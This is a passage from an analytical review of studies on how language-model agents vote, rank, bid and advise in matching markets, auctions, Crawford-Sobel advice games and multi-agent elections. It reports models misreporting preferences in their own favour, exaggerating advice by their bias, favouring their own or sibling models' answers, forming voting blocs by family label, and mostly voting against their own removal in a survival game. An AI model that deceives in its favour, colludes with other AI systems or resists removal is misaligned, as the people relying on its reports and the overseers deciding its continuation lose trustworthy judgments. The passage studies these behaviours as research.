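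It is harder to say whether the agents misreported well. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared each agent's place with the one it would have received if everyone had been truthful. Agents that misreported under Boston often got a better place. Under EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even in markets where some false ranking would have helped them. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models understood Boston well enough to exploit it but not EADA.

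I would be cautious about the size of either effect, because the comparison uses the wrong baseline for judging an individual report.

 

In the three-student market under the Boston mechanism, suppose Ben has already switched to ranking Y first. If Ana stays truthful, she loses Y to Ben, finds X full and ends up at Z. If she ranks X first, she gets X. Her false ranking moves her from her last choice to her second, but the exploratory analysis would count it as a loss because she would have got Y if everybody had been honest. The analysis can also make the opposite error, crediting an agent's false ranking with a gain that came from somebody else's. Holding the other four reports fixed, as the voting benchmark does, would avoid both errors.

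Strategy-proofness did not predict truthfulness perfectly. When applicants chose in a random order, the agents were truthful 99 to 100 percent of the time. Top trading cycles, a procedure in which applicants in effect trade their priorities with one another, is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's truthfulness rates under it were mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under EADA. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA. In the pooled figures, agents in the job market misreported about 4 percentage points more often than those in the formally identical school markets. Complicated rules and a competitive setting both seem to lead agents to submit false rankings that gain them nothing.

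Some agents in the study named the procedure and its best strategy in their written thoughts, although the prompts mentioned neither, so part of the honesty under deferred acceptance may come from textbook recall rather than reasoning. The appendix also prints the EADA instructions as its example of the deferred acceptance prompt. This is probably a printing error, since the agents behaved differently under the two procedures, but it leaves the exact wording of the deferred acceptance prompt unclear.

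### When one sentence removes most of the errors

If misreports under a strategy-proof rule are mistakes, a clearer description of the rule should reduce them. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this on four older models that still make such mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The models played students ranking four schools under deferred acceptance. The study measured error as the share of school pairs that a model put in the wrong order.

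With the standard description, the average error was 4.2 percent. Four schools make six pairs, and any false ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so at most about a quarter of the rankings were false. Adding an explanation of what happens after each acceptance or rejection cut the error to 1.7 percent. A shorter addition, beginning "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", cut it to 0.2 percent, which means that at most about one ranking in 80 was false.

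That sentence is true of deferred acceptance but not of the Boston mechanism, where a rejected applicant may find the next school full. The older models may therefore have been responding to a risk that exists only under the Boston mechanism. This would explain why such a short note helped so much, though the experiment can't confirm it.

Prompts that told the models to think more, by planning through the rounds or considering what other students would do or believe, made play worse overall. Telling a model to be risk-averse raised the ranking error to about 19 percent, even though caution gives no reason to misreport when reporting truthfully is always safe.

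Zhu and colleagues also replaced the full ranking with a series of questions, such as whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. With suitable priority orders, this makes it easier to see that honesty is safe, because the worst result of an honest answer to each question is at least as good as the best result of a dishonest one. The models gave 19 wrong answers out of 771, and 16 of them came from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This doesn't show that questions work better than rankings, because a wrong answer and a wrongly ordered pair are different units, and a student who gets a place after one answer never reveals an order.

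The same paper has cleaner evidence from auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The four models bid an average of $2.67 too little for items worth up to $49. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall was about 50 cents.

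The models also wrote a short plan before each bid, and in many plans they reasoned as if they were in an ordinary auction, where bidding below one's value preserves a profit. GPT-4o said it would bid low in 66 percent of its plans when winners paid their own bid, 68 percent when they paid the second-highest bid and 60 percent when they paid the third-highest. Underbidding is right only under the first rule. GPT-4o's stated plans changed little when the incentive changed, so its underbidding was a habit, even when its explanations sounded strategic.

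The models' explanations also did not show why their bids improved. Adding a note to the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written under that prompt repeated the point. A model's stated reasons for its vote may also fail to show whether its ballot is strategic.

These results come from older models. A panel of more capable models already played almost truthfully, so the better descriptions had little to improve. A designer could still add a sentence explaining why honesty is safe when the voting rule is strategy-proof, such as a majority vote between two options. That explanation would be false for a Borda count, because voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

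### People misreport too, often for nothing

The matching study took its instructions for deferred acceptance and EADA from Claudia Cerrone and colleagues' 2024 experiment with human subjects, so the model and human results can be compared fairly directly. The human figures for random-order choice come from other experiments with different instructions.

| Procedure | Truthful rankings, models | Truthful rankings, people |
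|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | 87% | about 70% |
| Choice in random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |

People were more truthful under EADA than under deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. The models followed the theory more closely than people did. But the 55 percent rate of truthful reporting under deferred acceptance is low even for people, and other experiments have found rates above 70 percent.

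Some people misreport their preferences even when they have experience with the mechanism. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training programmes to a system based on deferred acceptance. The students then ranked five imaginary programmes under the same procedure, each worth a gift card of known value. The best strategy was to rank the programmes by value, but 23.3 percent of the students did something else. Most of these students listed all five in the wrong order, while others left programmes out.

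The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of that gap arose because the experimenters gave each student a random test score that affected admission, and students with low scores misreported more. Students who misreported also tended to do worse on a reasoning test and to be overconfident.

The older models in the study by Zhu and colleagues gave false rankings at most a quarter of the time, so they made this mistake about as often as the medical students, or less often. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made it even less often. But the tasks differ in many ways, and the students had real money at stake.

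### An adviser with a bias

In the advice game, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The sender transmits a message, and a receiver then chooses an action $a$. The receiver wants the action to equal $\omega$, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias $b$. Their payoffs are

$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

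Suppose the number is 0.30 and the sender's bias is 0.12, so the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.42. If the receiver believes whatever it hears, the sender should say 0.42. But a receiver that knows about the bias will subtract 0.12, so the sender has a reason to exaggerate further, and the receiver should expect that too. Precise communication can't be stable because each adjustment gives the other side a reason to adjust again.

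Vague communication can survive in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy. The sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and each interval must be longer than the one before it by $4b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. With a bias of 0.12 there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the receiver responds with their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender that sees exactly 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 from either midpoint, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A smaller bias allows more intervals, up to seven at 0.01.

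*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the sender's role, using 39,569 calls. It is a companion to the voting benchmark, from the same group. Four of the models were ordinary, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

Left to themselves, the models announced the true number plus their bias rather than an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Such a message is literally false, but anyone who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the number. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the models scored about 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium.

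The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less consistently, and the four ordinary models almost never did. The program that first processed the messages hid this result because it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. Checking the text of each message revealed the error.

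A model could state the right intervals without working them out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. To check for this, the researchers also specified a number of intervals that was too large to be possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests that it was calculating. GPT-5.5 did so at most 2 percent of the time and otherwise tended to accept the impossible number.

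### Able to misreport, or inclined to

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can communicate strategically but lack the propensity to, because they do it only when a prompt supplies the structure. In an election, a model that can't find a false ballot that would improve the result for it may start casting such ballots after the next upgrade. If a model can find them but doesn't use them, something other than inability explains its sincere voting.

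The experiment is weak evidence of such a reason, because being vague would have lowered the models' payoffs. No receiver took part while the models wrote their messages. Afterwards, a program learned what each model's messages usually meant and used that to choose its actions. Against that receiver, a sender that reveals everything loses $b^2$, or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12, while one that uses the equilibrium intervals loses 0.0496. Telling a model the number of intervals increased its own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers concede that a model that cared only about its payoff would also have had no reason to be vague.

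It is also hard to call these advisers truthful because the prompts did not explain how the receiver would interpret the message. If the receiver took it at face value, the sender's best lie would be to announce the number plus the bias, which would produce exactly the action the sender wants. The models usually sent this message, which would mislead a trusting receiver in the sender's favor but do no harm to a well-informed one. The data do not show which kind of receiver the models had in mind, if any.

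An appeal to honesty did not stop the exaggeration either. One of the three main prompts told the model that accurate and honest communication was important. When the bias was 0.01, more than 98 percent of the reports under that prompt included it, even if every exception came from that prompt, which accounted for a third of the messages. The same prompt also stated the model's payoff, and some models may have read the task as a request to combine the two numbers, but the result is still a misreport in the sender's favour.

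The Boston markets are better evidence about whether models are inclined to misreport, because a false report could get an applicant a better match and the models often made one. But the study's example prompts give each applicant the goal of matching as high as possible on its list, much like the voting benchmark's strategic prompt. The result doesn't show whether these models would also misreport if instructed to rank truthfully.

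Models can also be willing to misreport without being good at it. GPT-4o underbid in auctions where underbidding could only hurt it, and agents under EADA submitted false rankings that often left them worse off. Better reasoning might make such models more honest under a strategy-proof rule, where the truth is the best report, and less honest under plurality or Borda, where a false ballot sometimes gets a better result. A model's truthful reports under one rule are therefore weak evidence of how it will vote under another.

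## Votes for oneself, for sibling models and for allies

In the tests so far, an experimenter usually wrote the voter's preference into the prompt. Many committees of models work without an assigned preference. Each model writes an answer or stands as a candidate, and then the models vote, sometimes for themselves or for a sibling, meaning another model from the same company. Such a vote may be sincere, if the model believes that answer or candidate is the best. It may be strategic, if the model thinks another is better but wants this one to win. Or the model may be playing a role, because the prompt describes a contest and contestants usually back themselves and their friends.

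### Voting for one's own answer

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 work as a group on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. At every step, an agent either submits a new answer or votes for an existing one. A new answer cancels the votes cast so far. Once all four agents have answered and voted, the answer with the most votes wins, and the agent that submitted it writes the final response after reading the others' answers and reasons. A tie goes to whichever tied agent comes first in the system's configuration.

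In the default setting, answers carried labels such as "agent1" and voters couldn't see each other's votes. When the labels showed the models' real names instead, three of the four agents voted for themselves more often. GPT-5's self-voting rose the most, from 81.0 to 88.4 percent. The number of questions that ended in a tie rose from 28 (14.1 percent) to 46 (23.2 percent). All 46 ties involved at least one agent that voted for itself, and 43 involved two or more, compared with 22 ties in the default setting.

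GPT-5's self-voting rate of 81 percent is more striking than the increase, because a random vote among four answers would pick its own only 25 percent of the time. Most of its self-voting therefore didn't depend on seeing its name. Sincere belief could explain a lot of it. GPT-5 answered 84.8 percent of the questions correctly when working alone, so it usually had good reason to trust its answer. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, which means all three must have picked the right option on at least 56 percent of the questions. On those questions, a vote mostly decides whose explanation wins, and voting for oneself doesn't make the group less accurate.

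The names may have changed what the models believed. If GPT-5 took its own name as a sign of quality, its extra self-votes were sincere, and other models might have made the same inference. GPT-5 won on 40.9 percent of questions with names visible and 29.8 percent without, a difference of 22 wins. But there were also 18 more ties, and if GPT-5 came early in the configuration order, the tie-break produced some of the extra wins. A count of the other three models' votes for GPT-5 would help settle whether they made that inference. A strategic explanation is less plausible, since the winner gets nothing except the job of writing the final response. The increase in self-voting is also only just larger than chance would produce, with a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference if GPT-5 cast one final vote per question.

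In another variation, the names stayed hidden but agents could see the votes already cast and the reasons for them. The first answer to receive a vote then won 67.8 percent of the time, up from 54.1 percent. Even the lower figure is well above a quarter, presumably because a good answer attracts both early and late votes. The rise was largest, from 40 to 80 percent, when GPT-5's answer got the first vote. Some agents mentioned the existing majority in explaining their votes, which suggests herding. A voter who follows the majority can still be sincere if it treats the earlier votes as evidence about the right answer.

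At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5 percent of the questions, but the group chose it on only 87.4 percent. That gap amounts to 16 questions, and on about five of them at least two agents were right. The group still got three more questions right than Gemini, the best single model on this test, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Self-voting may have caused some of the 16 losses, but when only one agent is right, the others can outvote it even if none of them favors its own answer. For the two variations, Tian and colleagues measured how the agents voted but not how accurate the group was, so the effect of the extra self-votes and ties on accuracy is unknown.

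### Good answers and biased judges

A model may vote for itself often because it is biased or because it writes the best answers, and its self-voting rate doesn't show which. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing how a model ranked its own answer with how other models ranked it. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

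Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but the other models also tended to put Opus first, and it ranked itself only 0.97 places higher than they did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself above 89.5 percent of competitors, a smaller share, but its bias relative to the other models' rankings was larger, at 2.94 places. GPT-5's 81 percent in the earlier experiment could therefore reflect a bias as small as Opus's or as large as Sol's.

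Showing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places, whereas it increased self-voting in the experiment by Tian and colleagues. The results are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ and ranking eight answers differs from choosing a winner. Still, they give reason to doubt that names always make models vote for themselves.

The study is also informative about sibling models. Each of the four companies supplied two models. Judges from the same company ranked their company's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues don't separate siblings from authors, because this average covers both, but the two published averages make a rough separation possible. Let $a$ be the author's bias and $s$ the sibling's, both measured against judges from other companies. If the average weights author and sibling equally, then

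$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation includes $s/7$ because the sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the original comparison. The solution is about 1.4 places for the author and 1.2 for the sibling. So on these questions, a model favoured its sibling's answer nearly as much as its own, without being told whose it was. Shared taste is a likely reason, since siblings probably learn similar ideas of what makes a good answer. The siblings may also be right about quality and the other judges wrong, but the physicians' review that could check this is incomplete.

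A judge's belief about authorship can affect its scores even when there is no writing style to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models then scored the selections. The models wrote no text, so the judges had no style to recognise. When the judges saw no authorship labels, the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity and removed two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

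The researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, and made half of the labels false. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. A model that voted according to these scores would be reporting its real opinion, but that opinion would be biased, so even sincere self-votes may not be informative.

### Former rivals choose a winner

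In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had models play a game based on the television competition *Survivor*. Seven models play each game under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the whole group and privately votes to eliminate somebody. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models.

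To find out whether voters favour finalists from their own company, Murphy used only the games whose finalists came from two different companies. For voter $i$ and finalist $j$, the regression is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_{p(j)} + \beta s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the voter chose that finalist, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two share a company. The term $\alpha_{p(j)}$ is a separate baseline for each finalist's company. Without it, OpenAI voters could look loyal only because OpenAI's finalists are popular with voters in general. The baseline is 61 percent for OpenAI's finalists, 50 percent for Anthropic's and 41 percent for Google's and xAI's. The estimate of $\beta$ is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.7 to 11.8.

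The comparison group includes voters made by the same company as the other finalist. These voters favor their own sibling, which lowers the baseline, so the measured preference would have been somewhat smaller if Murphy had compared siblings only with neutral voters. The baselines also don't distinguish a company's strong models from its weak ones.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own company's models | 95% interval |
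|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. Murphy says the effect is concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but there is too little data to support that for Google or xAI. OpenAI supplied 11 of the 49 models, more than any other company, so its finalists could have more sibling models among the voters. Given the high baseline, this can't account for most of their success.

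Voters have almost no reason to be strategic in the final vote, because they are already out of the game and majority rule between two options is strategy-proof. A model that votes for its sibling therefore probably prefers that finalist or is playing the role of a *Survivor* juror. Role-play alone doesn't explain a preference for siblings, however, because the anonymous labels don't show which players are siblings.

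Something in the game must therefore cause the effect. Models may recognise their siblings' writing. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models identify text from their own family more accurately than text from other families. But a model that recognises a sibling still needs a reason to vote for it. Shared taste could lead siblings to favour each other without recognising each other, and the medical rankings suggest that shared taste can be strong. Siblings may also vote for each other because they were allies earlier in the game, perhaps because they argue and bargain in similar ways.

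Murphy published the game logs, which could be used to test whether alliances explain the effect. If they do, siblings should choose each other for private conversations more often than chance would predict, and the 8.3 points should shrink once the regression accounts for past pacts and votes. To test whether style explains it, an experimenter could have an unrelated model rewrite every speech before the voters read it, which would remove the familiar wording but keep the arguments.

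The preference may not extend to other kinds of interaction. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether trading agents send misaligned emails at a different rate to partners from their own company, and found no clear effect (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.74 to 1.68). The result depended on which model labelled the emails, and one set of labels showed more misaligned emails to partners from the same company.

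Strategy is much more visible in the elimination rounds. In one published game, a player weighed three targets and chose the one whose removal would most damage a bloc that threatened its ally. The vote was strategic, but it's hard to call the ballot false, because nobody assigned the player a true ranking of whom it wanted out. Such voting is also part of the game, and winning brings the models no reward outside it.

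### Voting blocs among agents with family labels

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do know each other's model family. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), played two games. In one, they had to elect a leader with at least 75 percent of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove agents until only a few remained, and each removal needed about two thirds of the votes. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded or failed together, and agents received no reward for supporting their own family.

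The researchers varied only the model-family labels in the prompt. Some groups saw no labels. In the others, the prompt told each agent its own family and the families of the other agents, using either the true labels or shuffled, false ones. To look for blocs, the researchers recorded how often an agent's vote matched the previous vote of an agent that had just messaged it. They also used a program to cluster agents that tended to agree, and scored how closely these clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

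| Labels in the prompt | Clusters compared with | Leader election | Removal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False | Families in the prompt | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Agents with false labels formed blocs with the family named in their prompt and mostly ignored their real siblings. The highest scores in the last row come from small, unequal groups, where some real siblings stay together however the labels are shuffled. Blocs still formed when the labels were "teal" or "coral" instead of family names, and in one version of the removal game the match reached 0.95.

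The blocs made the groups worse at their task. True labels reduced the success rate across the two games from 96 to 81 percent, excluding the 25-agent removal game, which almost no group could finish. Groups with true labels also took about 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more tokens.

Some agents gave reasons that sound like sincere belief. One Qwen agent said it voted for another because Qwen models "are usually reliable". Reputation can't be the whole explanation, though, because colours don't have reputations.

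Bloc voting might also be an attempt at strategy. Agents that have to agree on a leader need to narrow the field, and a shared label is an obvious way to do it. It was a poor choice in the leader election, because no family was large enough to elect a leader on its own. Bloc voting made more sense in the removal game. The group won once the number of survivors fell to the size of the smallest family, so the survivors could all be from one family. Del Giudice and colleagues describe both games as having no stakes for individual agents, but a model could easily interpret them otherwise. The elected leader becomes the group's only direct channel to humans, and it is unclear whether "You WIN" in the removal game's prompt includes agents already removed.

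Role-play is the explanation that best fits the results with false labels. The prompt's first sentence tells the agent that it is, for example, a "Gpt agent", and many agents adopted that identity. A Qwen model with that label wrote, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." In a separate test, the models named their own family correctly only 35 percent of the time when the prompt gave no label, and they repeated a false label 78 percent of the time. They seem to have had little family identity beyond what the prompt supplied. It's less clear whether they were playing a part or had learned from human writing a general habit of siding with their own group. Listing the labels in a table, without telling the agent "you are" anything, would help distinguish these explanations.

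Labels also affect votes on questions with right answers. Del Giudice and colleagues had agents elect a leader whose answer to a GPQA-Diamond question became the group's answer. With nine agents, true labels reduced the success rate from 82 to 75 percent. They illustrate this with a question about how many stars a telescope could detect. A Qwen agent that had answered three backed another Qwen agent, then switched to that agent's answer, two, which the group submitted. Tian and colleagues use the same question as an example of a group outvoting a correct member, but they mark two as correct, while Del Giudice and colleagues mark three. At least one answer key is wrong, so the statistics are better evidence than either example.

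Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that group membership also affects the answers models give. Twelve open-weight models saw seven other participants unanimously give a wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7 percent when the others belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they belonged to a different one. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the difference. The agents in the election games also reasoned before they voted, often at length, but still formed blocs. Reasoning may help less when the question is whom to support, because there is often no correct answer.

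The election games showed no blocs without labels, but *Agent Island* found that anonymous players preferred their siblings. These results may be compatible, because an 8-point preference is detectable in thousands of observations but probably too small to split a group into clusters. The *Agent Island* players also wrote long speeches, so style and taste could influence votes more than in the election games, where messages were short. System designers can prevent label-based blocs by hiding the labels from the agents, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend. But the medical judges favoured their own answers even without names, so hiding names won't remove that bias.

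### When voters can gain from the result

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave models a direct incentive to vote for themselves. The agents read a legal dilemma about AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earned 5 points each. The study compared groups of ten different open models with groups of five copies of one model.

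Agents voted for themselves less in mixed groups than in uniform groups. In mixed groups, self-voting rates ranged from 3 percent for Gemma3 to 44 percent for Llama3, and most were between 15 and 33 percent. In uniform groups, Llama2 voted for itself 87 percent of the time, Qwen3 74 percent and Gemma2 55 percent. Agents in mixed groups also changed their votes more often, in 72 percent of consecutive rounds compared with 43 percent in uniform groups. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity suppresses self-support.

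The comparison can't show that, because the mixed groups were also twice as large. A random voter picks itself 10 percent of the time in a group of ten and 20 percent in a group of five. Group size also affects edge density, the share of possible links between voters and candidates that occur. Edge density was 0.11 in mixed groups and 0.25 in uniform ones, and Hota and Jokinen read the higher value as a sign of denser mutual support. But if each agent casts one vote, ten agents fill 10 of 90 possible links and five agents fill 5 of 20, so these values follow from group size alone.

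Group size doesn't fully explain the difference in how often agents switched their votes. Random voters would switch in 90 percent of rounds in the larger groups and 80 percent in the smaller ones, a much narrower gap than the observed one. Self-voting probably accounts for some of the rest, since an agent that always votes for itself never switches. Hota and Jokinen rightly treat the results from uniform groups as descriptive, because those groups played each dilemma only once per model. Mixed groups of five and uniform groups of ten would give a fair comparison.

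The scoring makes self-voting a sensible strategy. If all five agents vote for themselves, they tie and each gets 5 points. An agent that votes for another agent gives it a second vote and the win, and gets nothing itself. No agent gains by changing its vote alone, so universal self-voting is an equilibrium. It also gives the group more points in total, 25 instead of the 10 for a single winner. The same logic applies to groups of ten, but agents in those groups mostly voted for others. Either these agents weren't maximising points or they didn't expect the rest to vote for themselves.

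Agents may also vote for themselves because they sincerely believe their own proposals are best. Five copies of one model are likely to write similar laws, and when the proposals are about equally good, even a slight preference for one's own can produce many self-votes. In a mixed group, the proposals differ more, and an agent can find another proposal better despite that preference.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests self-interest in a more controlled way. Agents sharing a simulated resource voted on proposals to remove one of them from the game, and the ballot either named that agent or said only that one agent would be removed. When removal was not immediate, naming the agent reduced approval from 53.8 to 15.3 percent if the voter was the target, but only from 56.1 to 50.6 percent if the target was someone else.

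The difference shows that the voters' own stake affected how they voted. The votes can still be sincere rather than strategic, because a model that would rather stay in the game votes sincerely when it rejects its own removal. They could also be role-play, since a character in a survival game would vote the same way. A careful reader could work out the target even in the version without names, so some of the earlier approvals may have come from agents that hadn't noticed they were voting themselves out.

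### An experiment to separate the three explanations

None of these studies recorded what a voter believed independently of its vote. An experiment could do so by having five models answer questions with known answers and, before they vote, privately asking each model how likely each proposed answer is to be correct. In some runs, the experimenters should ask only after the vote, in case asking first changes how the models vote. A model that rates its own answer highest and votes for it is probably sincere, even if it overrates that answer. If it rates another answer higher and still votes for its own, its vote reflects something other than its belief about which answer is correct.

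The experimenter could then change one feature of the election at a time:

| Change | Sincere voter | Voter that wants its own answer to win | Role-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a correct group answer instead of for winning | Same vote | Fewer self-votes | Probably the same vote |
| The voter's own answer can no longer win | Still votes for itself if it rates its answer highest | No reason left to vote for itself | Probably still votes for itself |
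| "Quality check" instead of "contest" in the prompt | Same vote | Same vote | Fewer self-votes |

False authorship labels, as in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, would also help test whether a model votes for an answer because it believes the answer is better. If a false "own" label raises both the model's private rating of an answer and the number of votes it gives that answer, the label has changed the model's opinion. If only the votes change, the model is favouring the answer for some reason other than its quality.

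The predictions for role-players are the least certain, because a model could play an impartial judge as readily as a contestant. A model that follows a scoring rule may just be obeying the prompt, so the experiment should also include runs without points.

It would also need more data than Tian and colleagues had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in self-voting from 81 to 88 percent, an experimenter would need around 400 independent votes per condition, about twice the number of questions in GPQA-Diamond.

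## List order, labels, ballot format and persona

The order of the options shouldn't change a voter's ballot, whether the voter is sincere or strategic, but it sometimes changes the ballots of LLM agents. The tally then partly reflects the layout of the prompt, and an experimenter who overlooks this can mistake an effect of list order for a preference or a strategy. The ballot format, the numbers next to the options and the persona in the prompt can also change votes.

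### The Zurich budget vote

Yang and colleagues varied list order, labels, ballot format and persona in one election. In the original experiment, 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich. There was one project for each combination of district (four in all), topic (nature, culture or transport) and cost (5,000 or 10,000 francs). The researchers then replaced the students with 180 runs of GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2 70B. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of which problems can occur than of how often they occur now.

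There were four ballot formats. Voters could approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, divide ten points among projects, or rank their top five. For each format, the researchers ranked the 24 projects by their totals. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects, $C$ is the number of pairs of projects that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Dividing by the number of pairs, which is 276 for 24 projects, gives a score between −1 for opposite rankings and 1 for identical ones. Unrelated rankings of 24 projects score between about −0.29 and 0.29 in 95 percent of cases.

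| Voters | Average τ between formats | Pairs that change order, out of 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.81 | about 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 | about 40 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.45 | about 76 |

GPT-4 was nearly as consistent as the students, and LLaMA-2 was much less so. The definition of a sincere ballot assumes that a voter has one set of preferences to report in whatever form the rule requires, and LLaMA-2 hardly met that condition.

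In one published set of ballots, GPT-4 approved four projects, all about cycling, when it could approve any number. When it had to rank five, it put car-free Sunday festivals first and a cooking workshop for children second, and left out all four cycling projects. One set of ballots can't prove that the format caused the change. The totals from 180 ballots are better evidence because they average out most of the randomness.

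Each model also varied little in how many projects it approved. Students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24. LLaMA-2's counts clustered around 7, and GPT-4's clustered even more tightly, with a median of 5.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dividing ten points among the options may suit LLM voters better than ranking them, because GPT-4's results were most consistent in that format. I would not generalise from this, since LLaMA-2 often assigned more than ten points.

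### Reversing the list and the numbers

The researchers next reversed the order of the list. LLaMA-2's new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with its old one, so the two had no detectable connection. When they reversed only the project numbers, two of LLaMA-2's previous top three projects stayed at the top. Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing the numbers moved some of its least popular projects up its ranking.

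Random sampling alone would change a ranking somewhat, but probably not this much. When the researchers changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, the new rankings still had a τ above 0.8 with the old ones.

Yang and colleagues found no sign that the models favour early items. The correlation between a project's number and its final rank was 0.01 for GPT-4 and −0.09 for LLaMA-2. This is a weak test, because with 24 projects only a correlation beyond about 0.4 in either direction would be statistically significant, and a preference for the middle of the list might not show up. The list was also grouped by district, so a project's position was tied to its location.

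Reversing the list could change the result so much because all 180 voters saw the same order. Without personas, they were 180 draws from one distribution, so anything that shifted the distribution affected every voter. Individual voters gave convincing reasons for their choices, and the effect of the order was visible only in the totals. The experiment included no comparable test of the students, so it doesn't show whether the order would have affected people less.

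### Personas and temperature

Both models strongly favored certain projects by default. GPT-4 gave a free bike-repair workshop more than five times the share of votes that students gave it, and LLaMA-2 gave a children's festival almost eleven times the students' share. The prompt described the voter as a university student, and Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 relied on a stereotype of what students want.

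They then gave each model voter a persona based on one student's survey answers about district, favourite category and the importance of cost. To compare two ballots, they divided the number of projects that both voters chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two random ballots of five projects would score about 0.13. Personas raised GPT-4's average match with the students from 0.18 to 0.30, or from roughly 1.5 to 2.3 shared projects out of five. LLaMA-2's average rose from 0.14, barely above chance, to 0.21.

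The group results also improved with personas. The τ between GPT-4's ranking of the projects and the students' ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.54. LLaMA-2's rose from −0.04 to 0.12, but both LLaMA-2 values are within the range for unrelated rankings. Asking the models to reflect on their interests before they saw the projects made no significant difference.

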